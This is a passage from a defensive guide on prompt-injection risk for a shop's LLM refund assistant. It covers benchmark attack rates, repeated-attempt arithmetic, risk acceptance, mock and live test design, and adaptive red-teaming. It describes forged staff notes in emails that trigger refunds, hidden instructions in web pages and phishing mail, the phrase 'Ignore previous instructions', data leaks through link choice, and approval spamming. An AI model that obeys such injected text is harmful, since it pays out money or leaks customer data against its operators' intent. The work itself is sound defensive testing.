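The ranking of models can change with the test, so a team that chooses a model by its result on one test may be choosing the weakest on another. On OpenAI's indirect tests, as TechRepublic reports them, Luna did best of the three GPT-5.6 models at 2.94%, followed by Terra at 3.32% and Sol at 3.77%. Anthropic found the reverse order on Gray Swan's benchmark, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

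The kind of task matters just as much. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all attacks in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The shop's assistant neither writes code nor operates a computer this way.

Some of the difference also comes from the attacker. OpenAI had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in a copy of the competition's scenarios. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of them, while human attackers had found one in 13% against the same model.

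This raises a doubt about OpenAI's own figures, because the company used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and continued the approach with Astra. The models were therefore familiar with the attacker's style, even though the test scenarios were new to them. Between Sol and Astra, the success rate of GPT-Red's indirect attacks fell by a factor of about 18, while that of Gray Swan's attacks fell by a factor of about three. The two tests count attempts differently, which may explain part of the difference, and familiarity with GPT-Red could explain some of the rest.

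An average success rate can also hide a type of attack that succeeds much more often. GPT-Red discovered a type of direct attack that imitates the model's own reasoning. OpenAI puts its success rate at "below 10%" against Sol, down from 95% against GPT-5.1. That could still be far above the 0.05% average for direct attacks, and an attacker can choose which type to use.

The shop should also check which safeguards a figure includes. Anthropic's probes inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, and run in many of the company's own products. The shop built its own application, so it should use the figures measured without probes unless Anthropic confirms that the probes cover its traffic.

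Finally, the tests may not contain anything like the lamp email. In OpenAI's tests, the attacker controls only one message, whereas a visitor to the shop's chat window can send several. The indirect tests also assume that an honest user has set a task, but there is no such user when the shop receives an email. Gray Swan's scenarios include unintended payments, but a model may be more likely to refuse a payment to a stranger than a refund, because the assistant issues refunds every day.

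The figures still help the shop choose between models, provided that it compares results from the same test. They also show that no vendor claims to have reached zero across all its tests. The risk entry should state each rate with its test conditions: "2.0% within 15 attempts; Claude Opus 5 without added safeguards; Gray Swan's 28 scenarios; not our tools, instructions or email." If the shop moves to Opus 5.5, it needs the figures for that model.

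A June 2026 comparison by VentureBeat lists no published injection benchmark for Google's Gemini 3 models. The entry for a model like that should read "no published rate" rather than "low".

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker can send more than one email. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened to the others. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

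1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Even a small *p* gives a patient attacker a large overall chance of success. With *p* at 0.2%, the chance of at least one success passes 50% after about 350 attempts. A shop might notice 350 strange emails in a day, but probably not one a day for a year.

However, the formula often doesn't match test results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for a 2025 model on an older Gray Swan benchmark, where a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. At that rate, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100, but the reported figures were 33.6% and 63%.

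The main reason is probably that the scenarios weren't equally difficult. If each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in 63 of 100 scenarios and no chance in the other 37, the average over all 100 would be 4.7%, as reported.

| Attempts | Formula with 4.7% everywhere | Imagined mixture | Reported for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 34% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63% |

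After ten attempts, each of the 63 weak scenarios has a 54% chance of having failed at least once, so about 34 of them will have failed. After 100 attempts, nearly all 63 have failed, and none of the other 37 have. The later attempts add little because they target scenarios that the attacker has already broken or can't break.

This mixture is made up to fit the figures, and others would fit about as well. The real scenarios surely don't fall into two groups, and some that survived 100 attempts might fail on the 500th. But whenever difficulty varies and attempts within each scenario are independent, putting the average rate into the formula overstates the share of scenarios that an attacker breaks.

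Opus 5 is a more extreme example. Anthropic tested it on 14 computer-use tasks, with 200 attack attempts on each. With extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, 0.54% of attempts succeeded. The formula would predict at least one successful attack on about nine of the 14 tasks. Instead, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one task, so its own rate was about 7.5% per attempt.

The formula is too pessimistic for an average over many applications, but the shop has only one refund tool and doesn't know whether it resembles the 13 tasks that resisted the attack or the one that failed. If it resembles the one that failed, there is a 54% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, and an entry that quotes 0.54% is far too low. Only tests of the shop's own assistant can reduce this uncertainty, and a small number of them would leave a wide margin of error.

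Real attempts also aren't independent. An attacker learns from failures, which raises his chances on the next try, and once he finds wording that works, it will probably work again. At best, the formula describes how long he needs to get the first refund. After that, the daily cap determines the loss, so the entry gives $3,500 instead of multiplying $50 by a percentage.

### Whether anyone will try

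OWASP published a new edition of its list of the ten most important risks for language-model applications on 4 August 2026, and prompt injection is again first. However, it wouldn't have made the list if OWASP had used incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

According to Cyber Security News, OWASP's ranking gives about 75% of the weight to a vote among practitioners and 25% to a collection of 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. ReversingLabs explains that OWASP wanted the incidents to move a risk up or down somewhat, but didn't want imperfect data to change the list drastically.

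OWASP explains the gap by saying that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, but the incident count would look the same if few criminals had tried. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know how many attempts defenders had blocked, or how often companies with poor defenses lose money.

Another reason to distrust a low count is that the shop may never discover the incident, because the lamp refund looks like any other refund. Even if it did, it probably wouldn't report a $48 loss to a public database.

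OWASP's ranking is a good reason to take injection seriously, but it can't supply a probability for the risk entry because the vote behind it reflects what security people worry about across all kinds of applications. OWASP's design advice is more useful here. Like David C, OWASP recommends assuming that some injections will succeed and limiting what the model can then do.

People are at least attempting prompt injection through public web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers two investigations from April 2026. Google searched a public archive of two to three billion web pages a month and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, meant for AI agents that can spend money. It also found the same templates on several sites, which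 suggests that attackers share tools. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

These findings apply to the shop only indirectly. Its assistant doesn't browse the web, and Google's search excluded social media and didn't cover private email. The 32% rise also means little without the starting number. Forcepoint looked for phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions", a method that would miss a forged staff note. Finding a hostile page also doesn't show that any agent obeyed it.

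The phishing emails that Barracuda found, with hidden instructions for AI assistants, are closer to the shop's situation. They support the entry's judgment that somebody will probably try within a year, as does the fact that an attempt costs nothing and can pay $50. The entry labels this as a judgment. The shop's own records will soon be better evidence. If the detector sends three emails with forged approvals to staff in its first month, the author can replace "probably" with a number and note that the detector counts only the attempts it recognizes.

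### Accepting the risk, and for how long

Whoever accepts the risk needs authority over both the money and the feature. The developer who built the refund tool has authority over neither, and has an interest in keeping the tool. At this shop, the head of operations can accept a possible loss of $3,500. The owner might need to be the one who accepts the risk of leaking customers' addresses, because the leak would harm people who never agreed to that risk.

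The entry should also explain why the shop accepts the risk, especially where it departs from common advice. TechRepublic recommends mandatory human approval for all payments. The shop could defend its exception by comparing the cost of approvals with the losses they would prevent. Suppose it issues 40 small refunds a day and staff need two minutes to approve each one. At $24 an hour, that costs $32 a day, or about $11,700 a year. Attackers would have to take the full $3,500 more than three times a year before the approvals saved more than they cost.

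The comparison is rough because it assumes that staff would catch every bad refund, which they wouldn't, and leaves out the delay for customers. But it lets the head of operations judge whether three full-scale thefts a year seem likely, without needing the exact probability of a successful injection, which nobody knows. It also shows the value of a cheaper control, such as a ten-minute check every morning, which would cost about $1,500 a year and cut the worst loss from $3,500 to about $500.

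The acceptance needs an end date because its evidence goes out of date. The shop should decide in advance what happens if nobody renews the acceptance by then. If nothing happens, people will ignore the date. The refund code could read the date from its settings and send every refund to staff from 1 February 2027 onwards unless someone renews the acceptance. The head of operations would then quickly learn that it had lapsed.

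The conditions for reopening the entry should be events that somebody will notice. "If the threat landscape changes" is useless as a condition, because the landscape is always changing and nobody at the shop is assigned to watch it. The refund code can send an alert on the day refunds reach the cap. Raising the refund limit requires editing a particular line, where a comment can point the developer to the entry. A change of model is on the list because the published rates and the shop's own tests apply only to the versions tested.

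### When the right entry is "not built"

Suppose the shop now wants the assistant to help customers who have lost access to their email account. A customer would write from a new address, and the assistant would replace the old address on the shop account with the new one.

Someone could then take over another customer's account, with its order history and saved payment details, by sending an email that contains injected instructions or just a false claim. The code can't check the request against a login, because the feature exists for people who can't log in. A daily cap of ten changes would still allow ten stolen accounts a day. The shop can't undo the harm by reversing a payment, and the customers who would be harmed haven't agreed to the risk.

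An author who tries to fill in the entry won't be able to state a worst loss that the shop could accept. The most accurate wording would be "an attacker takes over any account whose owner's address he knows", and no control in the document reduces that loss enough. A low attack success rate doesn't make the feature acceptable either. At the benchmark's rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts, which may not apply to the shop, a criminal with a list of 1,000 customers could expect to take over about 20 accounts.

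In this case the shop should leave the feature out and have staff handle these requests, requiring proof of identity. The assistant can still recognize such emails and pass them on. This keeps most of the convenience, because staff only have to do the part that needs checking.

Unattended refunds are different because the shop can name the largest loss, afford it and stop it from growing. If the shop couldn't enforce the daily cap in code, or if nobody with authority would sign the entry, the shop should treat the refund tool the same way as the address change.

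The document should keep an entry for a feature the shop rejected. Otherwise, a new developer may add it in an afternoon, since it looks helpful and needs only one more tool. The entry can be short: "The assistant does not change account email addresses. The worst loss would be takeover of any customer's account. The owner decided this on 7 October 2026. The shop should reconsider if it gains a way to verify identity that doesn't depend on the model."

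## Writing mock tests for the code around the model

The shop estimates that an attacker could take at most $3,500, assuming the refund code enforces the daily cap even after an injection has misled the model. Mock tests can check this assumption by having a script request refunds in the model's place.

Programmers call any stand-in a mock, so a reader can't tell from the word alone which part the tester replaced. The table below separates two choices. "Surroundings" means the accounts and services outside the shop's own code, such as the payment provider, the mail server and the customer records.

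| | Simulated surroundings | Real surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted model | Unit tests and recorded-response tests | Connection tests, such as a scripted $1 refund to an employee's own card |
| Real model | Sandboxed live tests | Production trials |

A unit test checks a small piece of code by itself. A recorded-response test replays a real model's earlier answer. A sandboxed live test calls the real model but uses invented customers and a fake payment provider that only records requests. In a production trial, the assistant serves a few real customers while staff watch.

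In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) mock the model in one example and the tools in another. For an assistant that helps drivers with their cars, they scripted the model's first replies to steer the conversation to a request for winter tires, then switched to the real model to see whether it booked the appointment. For an agent that diagnoses cloud outages, they kept the real model and faked the results of its tools. Temporal, whose software runs long multi-step programs, gives developers a fake model and a mock tool as separate helpers.

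"Live" is also ambiguous. LangChain's *Integration testing*, a guide for users of its agent-building framework, describes tests that call real model services and other external services. Another team might call a test live only if real customers took part. In the shop's document, "mock" and "live" refer only to the model, so each test entry should also name everything else the tester replaced, for example "Live: Claude Opus 5, fake payment provider, invented customers".

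The shop's own code should run in all four cells. If a tester also replaces the refund function, the test can't check the refund limit. Kohl and colleagues likewise warn that a test of how components work together provides little insight if mocks replace all of them.

### Scripting the model to misbehave

The most useful mock test replaces the model with a stand-in that behaves as though the injection had already succeeded. *Parallax* (2026) calls this "Assume-Compromise Evaluation". Its test program skips the model and sends harmful tool requests straight to the security layer. When the test included a real model, its safety training dominated the results, so the researchers couldn't tell a strong security layer from a weak one.

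The shop can change this method by putting the stand-in exactly where the model would sit, so that its request passes through the same code that reads the model's output and calls the tools. A tester who called the refund function directly would miss any other route to a payment, such as a retry job that resends failed refunds without checking the amount.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects and found that 152 had several routes to similar capabilities, where a control on one route might not cover another. The study did not confirm that any of these were vulnerabilities.

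For the refund limit, the test could look like this:

```
test "staff must approve a $500 refund":
    payments = fake payment provider with an empty list
    model    = stand-in
                 first reply:  request refund(order 1001, $500)
                 second reply: an answer about delivery times
    app      = the shop's real code, using this model and these payments
    today's refund total = $0

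    app receives an email containing a forged staff note

    assert: payments list is empty
    assert: staff queue contains refund(order 1001, $500)
```

The stand-in needs a second reply because the application returns the tool's result to the model and waits for an answer. Testing tools make these replies easy to script. Pydantic's *Unit testing*, part of the documentation for a Python agent framework, shows how to replace the model with an ordinary function that returns chosen tool requests. It also recommends a setting that blocks real model requests, in case a tester forgets to install the stand-in.

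The second assertion is as important as the first, because the first can pass without testing the refund limit. If the email detector recognizes the forged note and diverts the message to staff, the application never calls the stand-in and no payment occurs, so the first assertion passes. The second fails, because the queue contains an email instead of a refund request. The tester can then switch the detector off for this test.

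The stand-in would request $500 even if the email were blank, so the test can't show that the assistant resists forged staff notes. The test uses an email so that the request passes through the code that handles email. A second copy of the test should start from a chat message.

The stand-in should also make requests that a well-behaved model rarely would. It could leave out the refund amount, write it as words, make it negative, put two refunds in one reply or add a field that marks the payment as approved by staff. The last test would expose code that lets the model fill in its own approval.

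Developers often skip such cases. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) sampled 700 decision points from the code that handles model output in ten widely used agent systems. About 47% checked whether a value was present or had the right form, but the projects' own tests tried every outcome for only 22% of those checks.

### Splitting the refund

An attacker who can't get $500 in one payment can ask for it in pieces, so the next test does the same:

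```
test "small refunds stop at the daily cap":
    clock = noon
    today's refund total = $0
    for n = 1 to 11:
        model = stand-in that requests refund(order n, $50)
        app receives a new email from customer n

    assert: payments list contains ten refunds, $500 in total
    assert: staff queue contains refund(order 11, $50)
```

The first ten refunds go through because the head of operations accepted that loss. The test needs an eleventh request to check the cap, because a test that stopped after ten would pass even if there were no cap.

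Each request comes from a new email because a developer might have stored the running total with the conversation. Eleven requests in one conversation would then stop at $500, but an attacker could reset the total to zero by sending each request in a separate email.

The loop also handles emails one at a time, whereas real emails can arrive together. If two processes both read a total of $450 before either adds its own refund, both will pay and the total will reach $550. Another test should start both requests at the same moment, and it should be run many times because the fault depends on timing.

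Refund requests above the cap go to staff, which gives the attacker another target. A stand-in for the model could request 200 large refunds, and the code would correctly queue them all for staff, but tired employees might approve some. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) calls this "approval spamming" and studies a fixed budget for approval requests as a remedy. If the shop added such a budget, say three requests per customer a day, the same stand-in could test it.

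### Tests that pass whatever the code does

A developer might script the stand-in to give the answer the shop hopes for:

```
test "the assistant refuses a fraudulent refund":
    model = stand-in that replies "I can't issue that refund."
    app receives an email containing a forged staff note
    assert: payments list is empty
```

This test doesn't check the refund code, because the stand-in never requests a refund and so the code never runs. The test would still pass if somebody deleted the limit, the cap and the approval step. However, its name and the hostile email make it look like evidence that the assistant resists injection.

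A tester can find a mock test that doesn't check its control by removing the control, rerunning the test and seeing whether it still passes. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016) automated this check for ordinary software by deleting everything inside one function at a time and rerunning the tests. Researchers call a function "pseudo-tested" if tests run it but none fails when its contents are deleted. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) cites a study of 19 open-source projects in which the median share of such functions was 10.1%.

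A test can also run a safeguard without triggering it. *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (2018) describes a function that should reject a request with too few values. Six tests ran it, but all supplied enough values, so they would still have passed if the function had stopped rejecting anything. The shop would have the same problem if all its refund tests used a $20 request.

Automatically generated requests can cause this too. Pydantic offers a simple stand-in for the model that calls every tool with made-up values. In its weather example, the made-up date is in the past, so the code for future forecasts never runs. Similarly, a made-up refund amount could easily be under $50.

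For the shop, the removal check could cover these changes:

| Deliberate fault | Test that should fail |
|---|---|
| The code treats every amount as within the refund limit | A $500 request waits for staff |
| The code sends every refund to staff | The code pays a $20 request automatically |
| Somebody raises the limit from $50 to $60 | A $51 request waits for staff |
| The code keeps a separate daily total for each conversation | Eleven emails stop at $500 |

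The second fault wouldn't lose money, but it would remove the automatic refunds that the shop wants. The third fault is there because deleting the whole limit is a crude check. A test that requests only $500 would still pass if somebody raised the limit to $400.

When controls overlap, a test can pass even though one of them is missing. If the stand-in requested $600, the daily cap would block the payment even after the tester had removed the refund limit, and the test would still pass. The $500 request works only if the day's total starts at zero, so the pseudocode sets it to zero. If an earlier test had already paid out $20, the cap would block the $500 request too. A $51 request avoids this problem until the day's total gets close to the cap.

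Weak tests seem to be common in this kind of code. Xiong and colleagues inserted small faults into the code that handles model output in ten agent systems. On average, the projects' own tests caught 33.6% of the faults, about 38% were in code that no test ran, and about 26% were in code that tests ran without failing. The share caught ranged from under 4% in one project to 71% in Kimi Code, a coding assistant. Kimi Code's developers had built reusable helpers that produce realistic model replies and tool exchanges, which made it easier to test many cases.

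The tests were relatively thorough for rules about what an agent may do, trying every outcome of 15 of the 30 in the sample. Xiong and colleagues think this may be because a tester can replace the rule's answer with "allow" or "deny". This kind of test isn't enough for the shop's limit, because replacing the answer with "needs approval" shows that the code then waits for staff, but not that a $500 request produces that answer.

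The removal check is even more useful when a coding agent writes the tests. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that agents had used mocks in 68% of the repositories where they had worked on tests. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) points out that a generated test can run successfully but lose the original test's ability to detect faults. The tester should remove the controls in a throwaway copy of the code, so that nobody releases a version without its refund limit.

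### Recorded responses

A handwritten script contains only what its author imagined a model would send. A real model might write the amount as "$50.00" instead of 50, add an unexpected field or request two tools at once. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) therefore used real models in part of its testing, to find out whether its checks worked on the values that models produced when hostile content contained requests for forbidden files.

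A recording preserves one such output. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes how Docker's agent tool does this. During the first run, the tool sits between the application and the model vendor and saves each request and response in a file called a cassette. Later runs read the responses from that file, which takes milliseconds, costs nothing and gives identical results.

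If a live test misleads the model into requesting a refund, the shop should save that response. It can then replay the response, both now and after later code changes, to check whether the refund code stops that exact request. A recording of the model refusing tests the limit no better than a stand-in scripted to refuse.

Recordings become out of date when the shop changes the prompt, because the saved answer belongs to the old one. LangChain warns that existing tests will then fail and that the developer should delete the files and record new ones, but a test may still pass. According to its *Configuration* documentation, VCR.py, the recording tool that LangChain suggests, treats two requests as identical by default if they use the same method and web address. It ignores the body of the request, which contains the prompt. If a developer deleted the refund policy from the prompt, the test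 could therefore still replay the answer that the model gave when the policy was there.

The shop can configure VCR.py to compare the request body too. Any changed word in the body then breaks the match, so the test has to keep values such as today's date constant if the prompt contains them. VCR.py can store these values in the recording and supply them on replay.

Comparing the body also catches a change to the model's name, but not a vendor's update to the model under the same name. *Testing the Untestable?* (2025) lists these silent updates as one difficulty of testing such systems. Each recording should therefore carry a date and the model version, and the shop should replace old recordings on a schedule even if every test passes.

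### Secrets in the recordings

Developers usually store recordings in the code repository, where everyone with access can read them. rOpenSci, which maintains a similar recorder for the R programming language, says passwords and keys turn up most often in request headers, which can identify the sender. They can also appear in the web address, the request body or, more rarely, the response.

Recorders can remove these secrets, but their filters have gaps. According to VCR.py's *Advanced Features*, its header filter covers only requests, so login cookies in a response remain. Its filter for named fields checks only the top level of structured data by default. If VCR.py is set to replace a particular password, it misses copies inside compressed responses unless another setting decompresses them first.

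For the shop, customer data is a bigger problem than passwords. Every recorded request contains the whole prompt, including the customer's email, old tickets and order notes. A filter can find a password by its field name, but a home address in the middle of an email has no field name. The safest approach is to record only conversations with invented customers. The files also contain the shop's exact instructions to the model and, if somebody saved a successful attack, its wording, so access to them should be as restricted as access to the full security section.

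### Checking what reaches the model

A prompt-assembly test checks the input that the application builds for the model. The stand-in model in LangChain's *Unit testing* records every message it receives, and Pydantic has a similar function. The tester can put a harmless, unusual phrase such as "blue heron 4417" in an email and then search the recorded input for it.

The phrase should appear inside the part labelled as incoming email and nowhere in the developer's instructions. The tester should repeat this with an attachment, an old ticket and an order note, using a different phrase for each. This would catch code that marks new emails but not the same emails when they return as tickets. The test can also include the symbol that closes the email section, to check that the code doesn't let a customer end the section early.

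If the shop withholds the refund tool while the assistant handles email, the recorded input should not list it as an available tool. The tester should then script the stand-in to request a refund anyway. A model can output the name of a tool it wasn't offered, particularly if an old ticket mentions it, and the code has to reject the request.

These tests check that the label is present, and the prompt-assembly test would fail if the label were deleted. Ye and colleagues found that models sometimes disregard such labels, so passing these tests doesn't show that the assistant ignores instructions in email.

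Tests labelled as injection tests can check only the code around the model. Dai and colleagues found conventional tests in 137 of the 157 projects, but tests for injection or similar attacks in only eight. In one of those eight, the tests check that a fixed header comes first in the prompt, that the other parts follow in the right order, and that the code rejects suspicious file names. All of these are worth checking, but the tests would pass even if the model obeyed every hidden instruction.

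### What a passing suite supports

If the tests pass the removal check, the shop can write: "In version 3.2, with a scripted model and a fake payment provider, the refund code held a $500 request for staff. It paid ten refunds of $50 in one day and held the eleventh." One run is enough, except for faults that depend on timing, because the same code gives the same result every time. The claim covers only the requests and routes tested, so a new tool that can move money needs its own test.

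The fake payment provider also limits what the mock tests can show. It answers immediately, whereas a real one may take so long that the shop's code gives up and sends the refund again, paying the customer twice. A few connection tests with the real provider can check for this.

A passing suite also can't show that the shop's rules are good enough. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) makes no assumptions about how the model reasons, but says its guarantee doesn't apply if the policy itself permits an unsafe action. The $48 lamp refund is an unsafe action that the shop's rules permit.

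The shop can write a test for this gap too. The stand-in requests a $48 refund for a lamp that nobody has returned, and the test asserts that the code issues it. When a developer adds the check against returns records, this test will fail, which reminds them to reverse the assertion and update the risk entry. Until then, the test's name should include "known gap" so that nobody takes a pass to mean the gap is closed.

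The mock tests can't measure how easily an attacker can mislead the model. If the shop replaced Claude Opus 5 with a model that followed every forged staff note, every test with a scripted model would still pass.

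## Designing live tests that measure the remaining risk

The shop's risk entry admits that nobody knows how often a hostile email would lead the real model to issue a refund. A sandboxed live test can supply the missing number. It takes six steps:

1. Choose a path and a worst outcome from the path table, such as an incoming email that leads to a refund the shop doesn't owe.
2. Define the attacker's success as an act that leaves a record, such as a payment in the fake provider's list.
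3. Fix the model version, its settings, the prompt, the tool descriptions and the controls, and write them all down.
4. Prepare attack emails and ordinary ones, including genuine claims for broken lamps.
5. Run the emails repeatedly, each time from the same starting data.
6. Report the number of successes and the number of runs, with an interval for the true rate.

A model's output is partly random, so the same email can lead to a refund on one run and a refusal on the next. Some vendors offer a setting that reduces the randomness and makes results easier to reproduce, but if the live assistant runs without it, the test measures a slightly different assistant.

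The test program has to reset both the tickets and the day's refund total before each run. Otherwise, if run 12 saves its email as a ticket, run 13 may retrieve it. Refunds from earlier runs would also count toward the daily cap. After ten successful $50 refunds, the code sends every later request to staff, and a tester who counts payments will think the attack has stopped working.

### What counts as a successful attack

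The assistant's reply doesn't reliably show whether an attack succeeded. In the lamp example, it discusses delivery times while the refund goes through. The tester should count the refunds paid and separately log every refund the model requests, including those that the code holds. Once the shop checks refunds against its returns records, the payments should fall to zero. The logged requests will still show how often the model obeys a forged note, which a maintainer needs to know before removing the check.

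To detect leaked data, the tester can give each invented customer an unusual street name and search everything the system sends out for those names. The search can miss data that an attacker has disguised, as in the attack where Claude's choice of links spelled out a user's name. The test should therefore also count any message or web request to an address that the task didn't call for.

Models sometimes issue undue refunds even without an attack. To separate these mistakes from injections, the tester can run each attack email again without its hidden text. If the clean copies lead to just as many refunds, the problem is the shop's refund policy or its prompt rather than the hidden text.

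The test should include ordinary emails because an assistant that refuses everything would get a perfect security score. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the detector PromptGuard on an agent that used a small open model. With the detector, one type of attack succeeded only 0.24% of the time, but the agent completed 16% of its users' tasks while under attack, compared with 32% without the detector. The shop should report how many genuine claims the assistant handled correctly alongside how many attacks it resisted.

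Running the whole test once with the email detector on and once with it off would also measure how much the detector helps. That measurement would replace "by an unknown amount" in the control table.

### Checking the records or asking a judge

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark behind many published attack success rates, simulates four workplaces: an office with email and a calendar, a Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank. Each is a set of data objects inside a program, filled with invented content. Some fields, such as the body of an email, are placeholders for attack text. The agent gets a user's task and calls tools that read or change the data. Ordinary code then compares the data before and after the run to check whether the user's task was done and whether the attacker got what he wanted, such as a transfer to his account. The first version paired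 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases.

The alternative is to have another model read the transcript and judge whether the attack worked. This saves writing a check for every goal, and a judge can assess outcomes that leave no clear record, such as a reply that promises a refund the shop doesn't owe. But Debenedetti and colleagues warn that an injection that hijacks the agent may also hijack the judge.

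Judges also make ordinary mistakes. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared the verdicts of GPT-5-mini with AgentDojo's own checks. The judge caught every attack that succeeded, but only 29% of the attacks on GPT-5 that it labelled successful had achieved their goal. For attacks on the small open model Qwen3-4B, the figure was 52%.

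This comparison is somewhat unfair to the judge, which was designed to guide a search for better attacks and so scored the agent's apparent intent from its first response alone. A judge with the full transcript should do better. Overall accuracy can also be misleading, since the judge's verdicts on GPT-5 were 86% accurate mainly because most attacks failed and it correctly classified them as failures.

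The shop should rely on its records for refunds and leaked addresses. It can use a judge for misleading replies, as long as a person reads every reply the judge flags and a sample of those it passes.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the tester tries 20 attack emails and none leads to a refund. If each attack had a 2% chance of success, the shop would still pass this test about 67% of the time (0.98^20).

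Working backwards gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible. If the true rate is *p*, then *n* independent runs all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, the expression behind the earlier formula for repeated attempts. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above the bound, a test with no successful attacks would occur less than 5% of the time.

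| Runs, all clean | 95% upper bound on the true rate | Chance of a clean test if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 67% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 30% |
| 129 | 2.3% | 7% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | practically none |

The third row matches the 129 browser scenarios in which no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with its added safeguards. Even if those were a random sample of the scenarios a browser agent might meet, up to 2.3% of all such scenarios could still be vulnerable.

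Which row of the table the shop needs depends on how much harm a successful attack could do. For refunds, the daily cap and the Monday check limit the loss to $3,500 whether the success rate is 1% or 0.1%, so thousands of extra runs would add little. They might be worthwhile for attacks that leak order data, where a single success could expose many customers.

If some attacks succeed, the tester needs both a lower and an upper bound on the success rate. For three refunds in 300 runs, the Wilson interval, a standard method for small counts, runs from 0.3% to 2.9%. Reporting only "1%" would hide that the true rate could plausibly be almost three times as high. Even a single success is useful beyond its effect on the percentage, because the tester can rerun the email that worked to find out how reliably it succeeds.

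The tester should choose the number of runs beforehand. These formulas aren't valid if the tester keeps going until the result looks good or reruns a failed test until it passes.

### Why the bound covers only the attacks in the sample

The formula requires independent runs, and repeating one email doesn't produce a new attack. If a tester runs ten emails 30 times each and all 300 runs are clean, the shop has learned a lot about those ten emails. But they are a sample of only ten attacks, so the upper bound on the share of attacks that would work is 26%.

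In Hofer and colleagues' tests, the most successful attack on GPT-5 worked in only 4.7% of runs, but over four separate rounds it broke 30% of the 80 combinations of user task and attacker goal at least once. A report should therefore count both the successful runs and the different attacks or scenarios that succeeded at least once.

Even 299 different emails support a bound only for emails like them. If they all contain a forged staff note in English, the result doesn't cover notes in Polish, text in a photo or a fake message from the delivery company. It also doesn't cover attacks that haven't been invented yet, because nobody can draw a random sample of them.

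Attackers don't choose their wording at random. A true attack success rate of 1% could mean that every email has a small chance of working, or that one wording in a hundred works every time. In the second case, an attacker who finds that wording will succeed 100% of the time by reusing it.

The sample also loses its value once the shop has tuned its defenses on it. If a developer edits the prompt until all 299 emails fail, the result shows only that the prompt now stops those emails. The shop needs new emails, ideally written by someone who hasn't seen the edits, before it can state a bound again.

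Given these limits, a usable result might read: "0 of 300 different attack emails led to a refund, which puts the 95% upper bound on the success rate at 1.0% for emails of this kind. We ran the test on 1 December 2026 with Claude Opus 5 and the detector on. The emails used six tricks and were all in English. We did not test an adaptive attacker."

### Fixed attacks, adaptive attackers and human red teams

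A fixed set of attacks takes little effort to run, and its results can be compared from one version to the next. But it can badly understate the risk. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive search to defeat defenses that had stopped almost all of the fixed attacks they were tested against.

He and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "adaptive". A defense-adaptive attacker knows which defense is in place and plans around it. An iterative-adaptive attacker revises the attack after seeing the result of each attempt. A test can include one without the other, so the shop's report should say which kind the test used and what the attacker could see.

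Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) is a widely used automated attacker of the second kind. In Hofer and colleagues' version, one model drafts several injections, the target agent processes them, and a second model scores how close each came to the goal. The program keeps the highest-scoring drafts, asks the first model for variations on them, and repeats the process for up to five rounds.

The measured success rate depends heavily on the attacking model. When Hofer and colleagues looked for a single injection that would work across many tasks, GPT-5 as the attacker achieved the 4.7% success rate against GPT-5, while GPT-5-mini achieved only 0.4% against the same target. A team that tested only with the cheaper attacker would have underestimated the success rate by more than a factor of ten.

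The attacking model may also refuse to attack. Before the researchers reworded its instructions, 37% of the outcomes they examined for GPT-5-mini were empty injections. Sometimes it wrote an injection that warned the target about the injection. The tester should read a sample of the generated emails, because a run with no attack looks the same as a successful defense.

The search for attacks has to run against the model the shop uses, because attacks developed on another model may not work on it. Hofer and colleagues developed attacks on a small free model by swapping individual tokens, and these succeeded less than 2% of the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. TAP, run directly against GPT-5, succeeded more often.

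Unlike a fixed test, an adaptive test measures the share of scenarios in which a persistent attacker succeeds. He and colleagues stopped each search at its first success or after about 250 attempts. Against one of the models they had trained to resist injections, their strongest search succeeded in 4 of 40 scenarios. That is 10%, and with so few scenarios the confidence interval runs from 4% to 23%. The formula 3/*n* still works when no attack succeeds, but *n* must be the number of separate scenarios, so 40 scenarios with 250 failed attempts each give an *n* of 40, not 10,000.

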